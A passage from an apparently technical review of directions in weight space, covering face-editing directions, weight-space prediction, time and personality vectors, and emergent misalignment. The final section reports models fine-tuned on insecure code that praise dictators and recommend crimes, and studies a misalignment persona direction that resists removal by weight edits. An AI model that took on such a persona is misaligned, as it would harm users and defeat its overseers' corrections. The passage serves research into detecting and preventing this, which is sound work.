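The model with both vectors would have to give exactly the same answers as the model trained only to be polite, and also the same answers as the model trained only on contracts. An engineer who wants polite contract summaries needs both vectors to affect the same answer but change separate aspects of it, such as tone and content. The definition does not mention aspects of the output.

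Localisation could even be a disadvantage for a trait. If fine-tuning on customer-service logs affects only inputs that resemble customer service, the politeness vector will combine well with a recipe vector because it has no effect on recipe prompts. But to correspond to the concept of politeness, the vector would have to change the tone of replies to many kinds of prompts.

The Taylor expansion doesn't depend on separate inputs, so it still applies. For two small weight changes, the part of their joint effect that is not the sum of the separate effects is approximately

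$$\tau_p^{\top}H(x)\,\tau_c$$

where H(x) contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. For f(x) = abx with steps of 0.1, this gives the error of 0.01x. Halving both vectors halves their separate effects but cuts the interaction to a quarter. Politeness and contract vectors should therefore combine predictably at low strength, even on the same prompt. An engineer can check this by repeating the four-model test of the composition claim at several strengths.

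In this case, the vectors' effects on the model's scores for possible next tokens add. The model converts those scores into probabilities by exponentiation, so if the politeness vector doubles the odds of "kindly" over "now" and the contract vector triples them, adding both should multiply the odds by six. A rating of the whole reply may not change as regularly, because one different word can change everything that follows.

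The expansion gives no reason to expect a politeness vector τ_p to change only politeness. If g is a score for how much the model agrees with false statements, adding τ_p changes g by τ_p·∇g to first order. This change is zero only if τ_p is perpendicular to ∇g. If the polite writers in the training examples seldom contradict anyone, training would probably give τ_p a positive component along ∇g.

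Li and colleagues' result on aligned tasks suggests that subtracting a deference vector may not fix this. If politeness and deference depend on strongly overlapping patterns, the subtraction should remove some politeness too. Their proof covers a one-layer classifier, so for a large language model this is only a prediction. Testing it would require separate training sets for courteous disagreement and blunt agreement, so that politeness and deference no longer occur together.

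## Can attributes be found as directions across many fine-tuned models?

A single politeness vector mixes politeness with everything else its training examples had in common. With thousands of fine-tuned models, a researcher can try to separate these influences statistically. If some models are polite and brief while others are polite and wordy, the direction that correlates with politeness across all of them should contain less of other traits. The largest experiment of this kind used image generators instead of language models, and its attributes were features of faces.

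### Sixty-five thousand models, one face each

Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2024) describe a method called weights2weights in *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models*. They fine-tuned about 65,000 copies of Realistic Vision, a diffusion model based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, each to draw a different person. The fine-tuning linked a new word to the person, so that prompts containing the word would produce images of that person in any setting. At 220 seconds per model, fine-tuning all the copies would take about 165 days on one data-centre graphics processor.

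Dravid and colleagues trained the models on pictures of synthetic people. They started with photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with yes-or-no labels for attributes such as "male" or "bald". For each photograph, they used another generator to make ten pictures of one consistent-looking person, trained a model on those pictures, and assigned the photograph's labels to that model.

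Each model differed from the base checkpoint only by a rank-1 LoRA update to some of the matrices that connect the text to the picture, about 100,000 numbers in all. The researchers treated these numbers as a point and used PCA to reduce each model to 1,000 coordinates, one for each of the leading components. For each attribute, they fitted a linear classifier by least squares, which (leaving out a constant) finds the vector c that minimises

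$$\sum_i\big(c\cdot\beta_i-y_i\big)^2$$

where β_i holds the coordinates of model i and y_i is its label. The classifier draws a flat boundary with most of the bearded people on one side, and c is perpendicular to that boundary. Converting c back into 100,000 numbers gives a direction n, and the edited model is

$$\theta_{\text{edited}}=\theta+\alpha n$$

The size of α sets the strength of the edit, and the sign of α determines whether the edit adds or removes the beard. The edit changes the model itself, so an added beard should appear in every picture the model makes of that person.

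PCA alone would not have found these attributes, because moving along the first component changed age, hair colour and hairstyle together, and the second mixed gender with complexion. The directions also depended on how many components were used to fit them. In one example, a "goatee" direction fitted on only 100 components seemed to rely on skin colour, while one fitted on 10,000 could also change eye colour or clothes.

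### How well the edits worked

Dravid and colleagues held out the models of 100 people for testing. They compared their edits with adding the attribute to the prompt and with Concept Sliders, an earlier method that trains a direction from contrasting prompts. They used a face-recognition network to score how similar the person looked before and after the edit. They also measured automatically how much the whole image changed and how much better it matched a description of the attribute.

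| Attribute | Measure | Prompt | Concept Sliders | weights2weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Identity (higher is better) | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| | Change in picture (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| | Gain in match to description (higher is better) | 1.98 | 3.50 | 4.13 |
| Chubby | Identity | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| | Change in picture | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| | Gain in match to description | 1.12 | 2.21 | 2.16 |
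| Narrow eyes | Identity | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| | Change in picture | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| | Gain in match to description | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.59 |

The weights2weights edits did best on seven of the nine measures. In a user study, 25 participants preferred them to Concept Sliders 71.6% of the time and to prompting 87.2% of the time. This is unusually direct support for the claim that directions correspond to concepts, because one direction changed a named attribute across different prompts in models that were not used to find it.

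The edits were not perfectly selective, though. An identity score of 0.45 is low, even given that changing gender or weight has to alter a face. The table also doesn't separately score other attributes, so it can't show whether, for example, making people chubby also made them look older.

The comparison probably understates what Concept Sliders can do, because it used only sliders trained on text alone. The one for narrow eyes barely changed how well the images matched the description. Sliders can also be trained on pairs of pictures, which suit features that are hard to put into words.

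Several edits could be added to one model. In published examples, adding flat eyebrows, then a fringe, then straight hair to a woman's model left her recognisable. Dravid and colleagues report that adding two whole face models together instead blends the two people into one, because both models use the same directions to encode a face.

### A straight line in LoRA's factors

The points in this experiment were made from the entries of the LoRA matrices B and A, and not from their product BA. If the direction n changes B by b and A by a, the edited update is

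$$(B+\alpha b)(A+\alpha a)=BA+\alpha(bA+Ba)+\alpha^2\,ba$$

The middle term contains the person's own B and A, so the same edit makes a different change to each model's full weights. The last term makes the path curve as α grows. A weights2weights direction is therefore a straight line in the space of LoRA parameters, but it isn't a task vector that can be added to any copy of the base checkpoint. If A and B were both zero, only α²ba would remain, so adding the direction would have the same effect as subtracting it.

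Working with the factors is also risky because changing the sign of both B and A leaves BA the same but moves the model to the opposite point in the space of factors. If half of the training runs had ended with flipped signs, finding any attribute with a linear classifier would have been very hard. Starting every run from the same random A would make such flips unlikely.

### Attributes that occur together

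Most people with beards are men, so a "beard" direction might also make faces more masculine. Subtracting the average beardless model from the average bearded one would give a direction with this problem. A classifier fit by least squares can avoid it. If gender and beard each have their own coordinate, and some of the men are clean-shaven, the classifier can predict beards perfectly from the beard coordinate, with a coefficient of zero for gender.

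The problem returns when the coordinates are noisy. Suppose the correlation between being male and having a beard is 0.5, and the beard coordinate contains as much random noise as signal. Gender then helps predict whether someone has a beard, and the best coefficients become 0.29 for gender and 0.43 for the beard. Moving along this direction shifts the gender coordinate two-thirds as far as the beard coordinate. Every fine-tuned model contains some seed noise, so real directions probably also shift correlated attributes to some degree.

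Dravid and colleagues found that directions for different attributes came closer to perpendicular as they used more models. This included pairs that are probably correlated among the people photographed, either positively, like "male" and "beard", or negatively, like "young" and "bald". The researchers expect larger collections of models to weaken spurious correlations further. That should happen for correlations that arise by chance in a small sample, but not for those that exist throughout the source, because another 65,000 celebrity portraits would contain about the same proportion of bearded men.

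### Training a direction instead of finding one

Concept Sliders needs only one fine-tuning run per attribute. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, train a LoRA update to have the desired effect and then turn it up or down. At each step of making a picture, a diffusion model predicts the noise ε in the unfinished picture X, given a prompt. For an age slider, training pushes the updated model towards

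$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}(X,\text{person})=\varepsilon(X,\text{person})+\eta\big[\varepsilon(X,\text{old person})-\varepsilon(X,\text{young person})\big]$$

The original model computes everything on the right-hand side, so the method needs no photographs. The bracketed term is the prediction for "old" minus the prediction for "young", and η sets how much of this difference to add. After training, a user multiplies the update BA by a number α to get the weights W + αBA. Changing α moves the full weights in a straight line, unlike a weights2weights edit.

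Gandikota and colleagues report both gradual effects and reversals. The formula doesn't require half of the update to produce half of the ageing, or the negative update to make people younger, so these results are good evidence that the direction works as a scale. Reversal is less informative for sliders trained on pairs of pictures, because training requires the model to reproduce the "before" picture when the update is subtracted and the "after" picture when it is added. One such slider smoothly enlarged the visible area of people's eyes, up to 2.75 times. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) also uses the sign of a LoRA update, to switch the lights in a picture on or off.

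An age slider made from a single pair of prompts often changed race or gender too. To prevent this, Gandikota and colleagues repeated the pair with the same race named in both prompts, so that the update had to make people of each race older. Race or gender changed in 36% of pictures without this step and 10% with it. When they kept the step but removed the low-rank constraint, the figure was 19%. The slider's selectivity therefore depended partly on which attributes the researchers chose to list, and the step doesn't protect attributes they left out.

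Some of the stability also comes from timing. Gandikota and colleagues turned the slider on only after the early steps of image generation, when the layout takes shape. Testing the direction alone would require keeping the slider on throughout.

Sliders can control features that matter to users but are hard to define. One slider pushed pictures towards "realistic hands, five fingers" and away from "poorly drawn hands". Human raters judged the hands distorted in 62% of Stable Diffusion XL pictures made without the slider and 22% of those made with it.

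The two methods support different conclusions about weight space. In weights2weights, thousands of models already differed along a direction before anyone looked for it. A slider is a weight change trained to have a certain effect, such as making people look older, so it shows that at least one direction has that effect. Training with a different seed might produce a rather different direction that works just as well.

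### Predicting what a model was trained on

Other researchers, in a field called weight-space learning, try only to predict a model's attributes from its weights. They want to make public repositories searchable, because most of the models in them have little documentation. Han and colleagues trace this work to studies from 2020, including one by Eilertsen's group that predicted how a network had been trained and one by Unterthiner's group that predicted how well a network would perform on new data. A simple version of the method summarises each layer by seven statistics, such as the mean and variance of its weights. Reordering the hidden units doesn't change these statistics, so the method avoids the permutation problem, but it throws away nearly all the detail about the weights.

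Schürholt (2024), in *Hyper-Representations*, trained networks without labels to compress other networks' weights into short descriptions. These descriptions contained information about a model's performance, its training progress, and settings used to train it. Schürholt also generated working weights by sampling new descriptions. However, these attributes are mostly facts about training rather than concepts that a model might express to varying degrees.

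Predicting what a model was trained on from its weights is much easier when the models share a base checkpoint. Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, which calls a base checkpoint and all its fine-tuned descendants a model tree. They trained 500 small image classifiers from separate random starts and another 500 from one network already trained for one epoch on other classes. Each classifier learned 25 of 50 classes, and they used a linear predictor to identify those classes from the classifier's weights. Its accuracy was 84.4% for models from the shared start and 50.2% for the others, where guessing would give 50%.

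Adding models from other trees lowered the predictor's accuracy on the original tree from 84.4% (350 models from one tree) to 68.6% (1,050 models from three trees). This drop is consistent with each tree arranging its units differently. However, many public models belong to large trees. Half of the roughly 250,000 Hugging Face models with a known base were in 20 trees.

Horwitz and colleagues then built ProbeX, a method for larger models. It multiplies a layer's weight matrix by a set of learned vectors, called probes, and passes the results through a small network with a ReLU. Each probe acts as a test input to the layer. These probes are unrelated to the linear probes that researchers apply to activations.

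In a test on 4,000 image classifiers from four trees, ProbeX used one layer's weights to predict whether a given class had been in a model's training data. Each model had been fine-tuned on 50 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. ProbeX was 70.5 to 88.5% accurate, depending on the tree, compared with 61.4 to 71.3% for a plain linear classifier. The linear classifier had at least 25 times as many parameters as ProbeX, so it may have done worse because it overfitted, and not because the information was nonlinear.

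Another test used image generators, each fine-tuned on a few pictures from one category, mostly animal breeds. ProbeX learned to match a model's weights to CLIP's description of its category. When choosing among 30 categories that were not in its training data, it was correct 89.8% of the time. Without the ReLU, accuracy on these new categories fell to 56.4%, although it stayed at 95.3% on familiar ones. Directions were therefore nearly enough to recognise familiar categories, but recognising new ones required a nonlinear function of the weights.

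### Subtracting the base checkpoint

Every model in a tree contains the same base weights, so only the differences from the base can tell its members apart. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Reference Matters*, tested whether removing the base would make prediction easier. They built on a method from Heo, Seo and Yoo (2026), in *What Linear Probes Miss*, which applies probes to W, its transpose, and the products WᵀW and WWᵀ. These products, called Gram matrices, contain the dot products between the columns or rows of W. Shin and colleagues kept the method and subtracted a reference from each of its inputs. For a Gram matrix, if W = W₀ + Δ, the difference is

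$$W^{\top}W-W_0^{\top}W_0=W_0^{\top}\Delta+\Delta^{\top}W_0+\Delta^{\top}\Delta$$

This records how the weight change Δ relates to the weights that were already there.

The task was the same as before, predicting which CIFAR-100 classes each model had seen, so guessing would again give 50%. The models came from a ResNet and from three image transformers with the same architecture but different pretraining. Average accuracy over five runs, in per cent, was:

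| Reference subtracted | ResNet | Supervised ViT | MAE | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.09 | 92.41 | 81.24 | 77.88 |
| Random matrix of the same size as the base | 91.19 | 92.28 | 82.46 | 76.82 |
| Base checkpoint | 96.82 | 95.93 | 83.84 | 77.89 |
| Average of the training models | 95.36 | 95.47 | 84.80 | 77.84 |
| Learned reference | 97.33 | 96.51 | 85.24 | 79.11 |

For the ResNet, subtracting the base removed well over half of the errors. Subtracting a random matrix instead made almost no difference, so the content of the reference matters. The two ResNet figures, 91.09% and 96.82%, come from different layers because Shin and colleagues chose the best layer for each method. When both methods used the same layer, the gain was almost as large, from 91.73% to 96.50%.

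Subtraction cannot add information. For a linear classifier with coefficients c,

$$c\cdot(W-W_0)=c\cdot W-c\cdot W_0$$

and the last term is the same for every model in the tree, so a constant can absorb it. The likely benefit is that it makes small differences easier for the rest of the method to use. The method rescales each set of responses to a standard spread before applying a ReLU. If the base contributes values of around 100 and fine-tuning changes them by about 1, the rescaling leaves the changes tiny. Removing the base first lets them fill the whole range.

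Shin and colleagues tested whether a learned constant would work equally well. They left the base in place and trained a constant to add to the responses. When the constant started at zero, the ResNet result was 91.11%, no better than before. When it started at the value that removes the average model, the result was 96.70%. A suitable constant therefore existed, but ordinary training did not reach it from zero.

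DINO is the exception. Subtracting its base changed accuracy by only 0.01 points because it helped some inputs and harmed others. With one input at a time, subtraction raised accuracy from 68.29% to 69.47% for W but lowered it from 72.16% to 70.48% for WWᵀ and from 72.23% to 71.77% for WᵀW. The learned reference improved all three over the raw weights. It starts as the average of the training models, and training then adjusts it to improve prediction, so it can also remove changes that every fine-tuned model shares.

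The learned reference requires knowing which models belong to the same tree, but not the original base checkpoint. For the three kinds of transformer, simple clustering of the weights recovered the trees without error. When Shin and colleagues replaced 5% of a tree's training models with models from other trees, accuracy dropped by 2.3 to 2.6 points.

### A good predictor can be a bad control

Suppose a toy language model has two weights, w₁ and w₂. Its politeness is w₁ − w₂, and the length of its replies is w₂. A linear classifier can predict politeness perfectly with the coefficients (1, −1). But moving the weights by (1, −1) also lowers w₂, so the model becomes politer and its replies become shorter. Changing politeness alone requires moving along (1, 0). Yao and colleagues draw the same distinction in general terms, between probes and displacements.

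A predictor might even rely on weights that have no effect on the model's output. If polite training examples left a trace in the weights of a hidden unit that never activates, a classifier could detect politeness from those weights. Changing them slightly would raise the predicted politeness without altering the model's replies.

The more accurate methods make control even harder because they use nonlinear encoders. With a ReLU in the encoder, the direction that raises the prediction fastest can differ between models, so the predictor doesn't give a single direction for "trained on apples". Shin and colleagues tested only prediction. Their 97.33% accuracy strongly supports the claim that attributes can be decoded from weights, but it doesn't show that moving a model's weights towards a higher score would make it better at recognising apples.

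This makes the success of weights2weights more impressive. Dravid and colleagues moved the weights in the direction given by a classifier's coefficients, which might not have worked. Restricting the edits to 1,000 principal components probably helped, because real face models vary a good deal along those directions. A direction chosen freely among all 100,000 numbers could reflect accidents of training that predict a label but don't affect the face.

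### How far the directions reach

All the face directions come from one base checkpoint. There is little reason to expect them to work on another, because researchers have had so much trouble moving ordinary task vectors between checkpoints. The prediction studies also suggest that transfer is difficult. ProbeX cannot be used on a tree it was not trained on. Shin and colleagues shared most of their predictor among four trees, but this lowered average accuracy by 1.44 points, and each tree still needed its own probes and reference.

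The synthetic faces are a smaller concern because the directions also worked on some real ones. Dravid and colleagues started with one photograph each of 100 people and searched for the face model that best reproduced each photograph, adjusting only the coordinates along 10,000 principal components. The resulting models scored 0.64 for likeness, compared with 0.43 for ordinary fine-tuning on one photograph and 0.69 for ordinary fine-tuning on several. In published examples, the attribute directions also edited these models. The method did worse on faces with features rare in the original collection.

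The evidence is much weaker for subjects other than faces. Dravid and colleagues repeated the procedure with 120 models of dog breeds and 197 models of car types, using GPT-4 to help label the breeds. Their edited images show a golden retriever growing larger and a red van turning into a sports car. But 120 points vary along at most 119 directions, and if the points are in general position, a linear classifier that uses all of those directions can perfectly separate them under any labels, even random ones. A good fit to the dog labels would therefore be little evidence of a "large dog" direction, so the case for one depends on a few edited pictures.

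## Do language models' behavioural traits have directions in weight space?

Studies of traits in language models have used far fewer models than the work on faces, often only one or two per trait. The date of a text is a good attribute to start with because dates have a natural order, and a researcher can check whether the weights follow the same order.

### Models trained on different years

Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, fine-tuned copies of Google's T5, each on text from a single year or month, and subtracted the base weights to get what they call time vectors. Vectors from nearby years had higher cosine similarity, and models did worse on text from years further from the one they were fine-tuned on. For news text, the correlation between cosine similarity and relative perplexity was between −0.74 and −0.87 across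 three sizes of T5. The pattern held under both full fine-tuning, used for the smallest model, and LoRA, used for the two larger ones.

The 58 month vectors varied with the season as well as the year. A model's perplexity on text from its own month was on average 4.36% below the mean for that month. It was 0.04% above the mean on text from the same month of another year, and 0.77% above on text that differed in both month and year. The seasonal effect is small, but a single direction from "earlier" to "later" can't capture it because the seasons repeat every year. The correlation of −0.67 between cosine and performance for months includes each month's comparison with itself, so it overstates the relation between different months.

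To test whether the order is usable, Nylund and colleagues mixed the vectors for the first and last years of a dataset and tested the result on the years between. The averages for the largest T5 were:

| Model | News text, perplexity (lower is better) | News summaries, overlap with reference (higher is better) | Political affiliation, F1 score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 13.92 | 38.56 | 0.689 |
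| Last year | 13.84 | 35.09 | 0.697 |
| Half of each | 13.77 | 38.86 | 0.777 |
| Best mixture for each year | 13.75 | 40.11 | 0.794 |
| Trained on the tested year | 13.65 | 42.36 | 0.834 |

For political affiliation, the equal mixture closed 58% of the gap between the better end-year model and a model trained on the right year. It closed 37% for news text and 8% for summaries. Some of this gain may be unrelated to time, because averaging two fine-tuned models removes seed noise and combines what they learned from twice as much data. The best proportions are more convincing evidence of a link to time, because text from 2013 needed more of the 2012 vector and text from 2015 needed more of the 2016 vector. Mixtures of the January and December vectors followed the same pattern for the months between them.

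Averaging all the year vectors did not produce a model that worked well for every year. With the smallest T5, the averaged model scored 0.608 on political affiliation, compared with 0.710 for the best single-year model and 0.785 for one trained on all the years together. If the year vectors lay evenly along a straight line, their average would be the middle year's vector, so there was little reason to expect it to work well for every year.

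Analogies gave mixed results. Nylund and colleagues took a model trained on labelled examples from an early year and updated it with unlabelled text from a later one, using the analogy Ilharco and colleagues had applied to Amazon and Yelp reviews. This often improved performance on the later year, but the smallest model gained nothing on political affiliation, and the middle-sized one got worse on two of the five later years. Multiplying the original task vector by a constant, without using any later text, also helped on many tasks, so part of the apparent update to a new year came from changing the vector's length rather than its direction.

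### Personality vectors

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, applied the same subtraction to the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits in psychology. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 dialogues for each end of each trait, such as very extraverted and very introverted. The resulting models answered an interview-style personality questionnaire, and a GPT model scored their answers from 1 to 5.

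They then added each vector at 20 evenly spaced strengths from 0.1 to 2. The correlation between strength and score was above 0.9. If the score had simply jumped from one value to another, the correlation could not have been above about 0.87, so the effect was at least partly gradual. The effect also continued past strength 1, which gives the fine-tuned model. With the vector for low agreeableness, the model wrote at strength 1 that it was interested only in people who could help it, and at strength 2 it insulted the reader.

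Subtraction was much less effective. The table gives the score for the relevant trait. Adding a vector at full strength only restores the fine-tuned model, so the last two columns are the real test.

| Trait | Original model | High vector added | Low vector added | High vector subtracted | Low vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.24 | 5.00 | 2.06 | 2.28 | 3.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 4.89 | 2.02 | 2.76 | 3.22 |
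| Extraversion | 2.80 | 4.48 | 1.95 | 1.35 | 2.75 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.69 | 1.33 | 2.60 | 3.60 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 4.38 | 2.20 | 1.30 | 1.75 |

Sun and colleagues write that subtracting a low-trait vector raised the score, but their figures show that it lowered all five scores. They also report that the edited models tended to reply that, as AIs, they had no feelings.

The cosines between the vectors suggest why. They were above 0.3 across the ten vectors, even though half of them stand for the opposite of the other half. Let *h* be the vector for high extraversion and *l* the one for low extraversion, and write them as

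$$h=c+d,\qquad l=c-d$$

where *c* is what they share and *d* is what separates them. If *h* and *l* have the same length and a cosine of *s*, then *c* accounts for a fraction (1 + *s*)/2 of the squared length of each. With *s* = 0.3 that is 65%. The remaining 35% has to hold both the trait and the seed noise. The shared part presumably includes talking like a person with feelings, which both sets of dialogues would teach, and subtracting either vector removes it.

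The scores fit this account. Subtracting one extraversion vector changed the score by −1.45, and subtracting the other changed it by −0.05. Both changes include a common drop of 0.75, which the trait effect of 0.70 increases in one case and reduces in the other. For all five traits, the common drop was larger than the trait effect. Half the difference between the vectors, (*h* − *l*)/2, would cancel *c* and leave *d*, so it would be a better candidate for an extraversion direction than either vector alone.

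Combining the traits also weakened control. All five affect the same answers, and the definition of weight disentanglement does not cover that case. When Sun and colleagues added one vector for each trait, the average correlation between strength and score was 0.58, or 0.65 after they thinned the vectors with DARE. Asking for the personality in the prompt gave 0.83. They limited the strengths to 0.4 in these tests, and that narrower range alone would lower the correlation somewhat.

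They looked for side effects in two ways. Scores on AlpacaEval, which tests instruction following, stayed stable when they applied a single vector at every strength, but fell when they combined several vectors whose strengths added up to more than 2. On mathematics problems, the fine-tuned models' activations differed little from the original model's. Neither test shows whether an extraversion vector also makes a model more agreeable or more willing to accept a false statement.

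The vectors carried over to related models. The extraversion score of a model fine-tuned to role-play as Beethoven rose from 2.4 to 3.9. For a Korean model, the high vector raised the score from 3.15 to 4.44, while the low vector lowered it only to 3.00. Both models derive from the same Llama checkpoint, so these results only show transfer among models with that origin.

Steering activations towards the same traits seems less reliable. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that the effect of steering depended strongly on context, and that personality cues in the prompt consistently overrode it.

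### A misalignment persona in the weights

Emergent misalignment is a side effect in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of harmful example makes a language model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it when models they had fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code began praising dictators and recommending crimes.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, asked whether this change follows a particular direction. They trained the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, using both rank-32 LoRA and full fine-tuning. As a control, they used secure answers to the same coding requests. An automatic judge then rated answers to eight questions unrelated to code. The instruction-tuned model gave misaligned answers 3.41% of the time after LoRA on insecure code, compared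 with 0.34% after full fine-tuning.

To find a persona direction, they averaged the model's activations on misaligned answers and subtracted the average on aligned ones. Adding this direction to the activations of another model with the same pretraining modestly raised its rate of misaligned answers, to 2.8%, compared with about 1.1% for random directions.

A direction *p* in activations can be compared with a weight change ΔW because the weight change adds ΔW·x to the activations. The part of this along *p* is (pᵀΔW)x, so the size of pᵀΔW shows how strongly the update writes in the persona direction. Drake and Eberstadt divided the projection of each update by the value for a random baseline of matched size. The ratios, pooled over four training runs per row and column, were:

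| Model and method | Insecure code | Secure code |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, LoRA | 3.15 | 1.37 |
| Instruction-tuned, LoRA | 3.68 | 1.71 |
| Pretrained, full fine-tuning | 1.32 | 1.28 |
| Instruction-tuned, full fine-tuning | 1.43 | 1.45 |

Only LoRA on insecure code stands out. Its result is a little over twice that of LoRA on secure code. This ratio is a fairer measure of the effect than 3.68 because it controls for the effect of LoRA training on code in general.

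Most of the LoRA update still lies outside the misalignment direction. The activations have 5,120 dimensions, so a random update puts about 0.02% of its squared length along any one direction. A ratio of 3.68 raises this to about 0.26% if it is a ratio of lengths, or 0.07% if it is a ratio of squared lengths. A small component can have a large effect on behaviour, but the update as a whole is not a "misalignment vector".

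Random directions are also too easy a baseline. Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, and about 22% of the models' answers were misaligned. The weight updates had ratios of 2.40 and 2.16 for the persona direction, but also 2.00 and 2.01 for a sentiment direction. Any update may fall more along directions that a model already uses than along random ones, and Drake and Eberstadt treat this test as confounded.

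A similar problem appears in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), which studies the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Nadaf computed the weight change that would most increase the model's preference for misaligned answers, then compared it with the first step of training on various texts. The cosine was 0.0192 for insecure code, more than 6,000 times the value for a random direction, but it was higher for ordinary chat, at 0.0233. The informative comparison was between identical code samples that the prompt framed either normally or as teaching material. The normal framing pushed the model further towards misaligned answers in 69% of groups of prompts, and the difference was about 7% of the effect that both framings shared.

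The table may also favour LoRA because Drake and Eberstadt took the persona direction from models trained with LoRA on insecure code. They did this because full fine-tuning on that code produced too little misalignment to measure a direction. The ratios for secure code are low, so the use of LoRA alone doesn't explain the result. A direction measured without fine-tuning, for example from prompts for a reckless or a careful speaker, would make the comparison fairer.

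### The training method also sets the direction

LoRA and full fine-tuning differed in the sign of their effect as well as its strength. Drake and Eberstadt measured the cosine between the persona direction and the shift in the model's activations after each kind of training. The cosine was +0.17 for rank-1 LoRA, +0.11 at rank 32, +0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 for full fine-tuning. Over four runs of full fine-tuning, it averaged about −0.07 for both insecure and secure code, so the movement away from the persona came from the method and not from the insecure examples.

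Misaligned answers also fell as rank increased, from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. The rank-1 adapter wrote insecure code in only 1.4% of cases, compared with 5.4% at rank 64, so it had acquired the broad trait while hardly learning the narrow task. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that an update with few adjustable numbers can't easily learn where to put security flaws, and that strengthening a persona the model already has is easier. With more adjustable numbers, the model learns the flaws themselves.

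This explanation has narrow support so far. There was only one training run per rank, and the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. Full fine-tuning on insecure code does misalign OpenAI's GPT-4o, and full fine-tuning on bad medical advice misaligned Qwen. Drake and Eberstadt propose that bad medical advice starts out closer to the persona than insecure code does, but when they measured this distance directly, the two datasets barely differed.

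Even so, the contrast matters for anyone who wants to name a weight difference after a trait. Rank-1 LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same courteous replies might produce politeness vectors that differ in effect as well as direction. The first might make the model more polite in general, while the second might make it use customer-service phrases.

Other comparisons of training methods suggest the same caution. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA, unlike full fine-tuning, gives weight matrices new leading singular directions. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reported preliminary measurements in which LoRA updates overlapped slightly less with the original weights than full fine-tuning updates did.

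Reasoning vectors depend on the training method by definition. *Reasoning Vectors* (2025) takes two versions of a model trained on the same data, one by imitating solutions and the other by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers of its own. The vector is the second version's weights minus the first's. The paper adds it to a compatible model to improve step-by-step reasoning, or subtracts it to suppress such reasoning, and reports that adding it at full strength worked consistently.

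If both versions come from one base checkpoint, the base weights cancel and the vector is

$$v=\tau_{\text{RL}}-\tau_{\text{imitation}}$$

Adding the vector therefore applies the change from reinforcement learning and reverses the change from imitation. *Knowledge is Not Enough* (2026) criticises the assumption that this difference isolates a skill, and reports that updates from the two kinds of training are nearly perpendicular. That study trained a model by imitation first and by reinforcement learning afterwards. If the updates were also nearly perpendicular when each kind of training was applied separately to the same starting model, and were equal in length, about half of the vector's squared length would come from undoing imitation. The paper's method avoids this by using only the change that reinforcement learning makes to a model already trained by imitation.

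### One activation direction, many weight changes

The persona direction is a direction in activations, which many different weight changes can write. A rank-1 update BA reads the pattern A from the input and writes the vector B. For two such updates to the same matrix,

$$\cos(B_1A_1,\,B_2A_2)=\cos(B_1,B_2)\,\cos(A_1,A_2)$$

If two rank-one updates to the same weight matrix write nearly the same thing, with a cosine of 0.9, but respond to different inputs, with a cosine of 0.1, their cosine in weight space is only 0.09. A researcher comparing activations might conclude that the two models had acquired the same trait, even though their weight updates are nearly perpendicular. Updates to different layers are always perpendicular in weight space, even if they push the model's final activations in the same direction.

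Real adapters with a much higher rank can behave like this. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained rank-64 LoRA updates on one layer of Gemma 3 12B. One task taught the model to choose safe or risky options without naming either quality, and afterwards the model could describe its own attitude to risk. The researchers recorded what the update added to the activations on 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage. Nearly all of these additions lay along the same line. For the model trained to choose safe options, the words closest to this line included "cautious" and "lowering".

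They also trained steering vectors directly, which matched or outperformed LoRA on the tasks without a hidden trigger. But on a task where the model learned a numerical function under a code name, vectors trained from different random seeds had low cosine similarity to each other. So even in activation space, several directions can produce the same behaviour.

Researchers also disagree about the extent to which misalignment has a single direction. Nadaf reports a cosine of 0.90 between activation directions from separately trained misaligned models. Drake and Eberstadt compared directions from insecure code and from bad medical, financial and sports advice, after adjusting for the ways activations generally vary most. The cosine between code and medical advice was 0.27, and the other five pairs had cosines between 0.03 and 0.12. The adjustment lowered the cosine between financial and sports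 advice from 0.57 to 0.04.

Nadaf's experiment separates activations from weights more directly. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model read identical replies under two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. The differences in activations gave a persona subspace of a few dimensions, without any fine-tuning. Removing this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. Removing the persona subspace from the weight updates had no effect, with 26.6% misaligned answers against 26.7%.

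The two-weight network f(x) = w₂·w₁·x shows how this can happen. If its output is the strength of the persona, blocking every change to w₂ doesn't stop training from strengthening the persona by raising w₁. In a large network, training can likewise change earlier layers to increase the signals that existing weights turn into the persona. Removing the persona from the activations blocks all of these routes. It may block too much, however, because in Nadaf's experiment the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in its training data.

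Nadaf's three edits to the weights after training also failed to remove the tendency towards misalignment. After the most precise edit, about 97% of the activation pattern formed again inside the subspace that the edit was supposed to clear.

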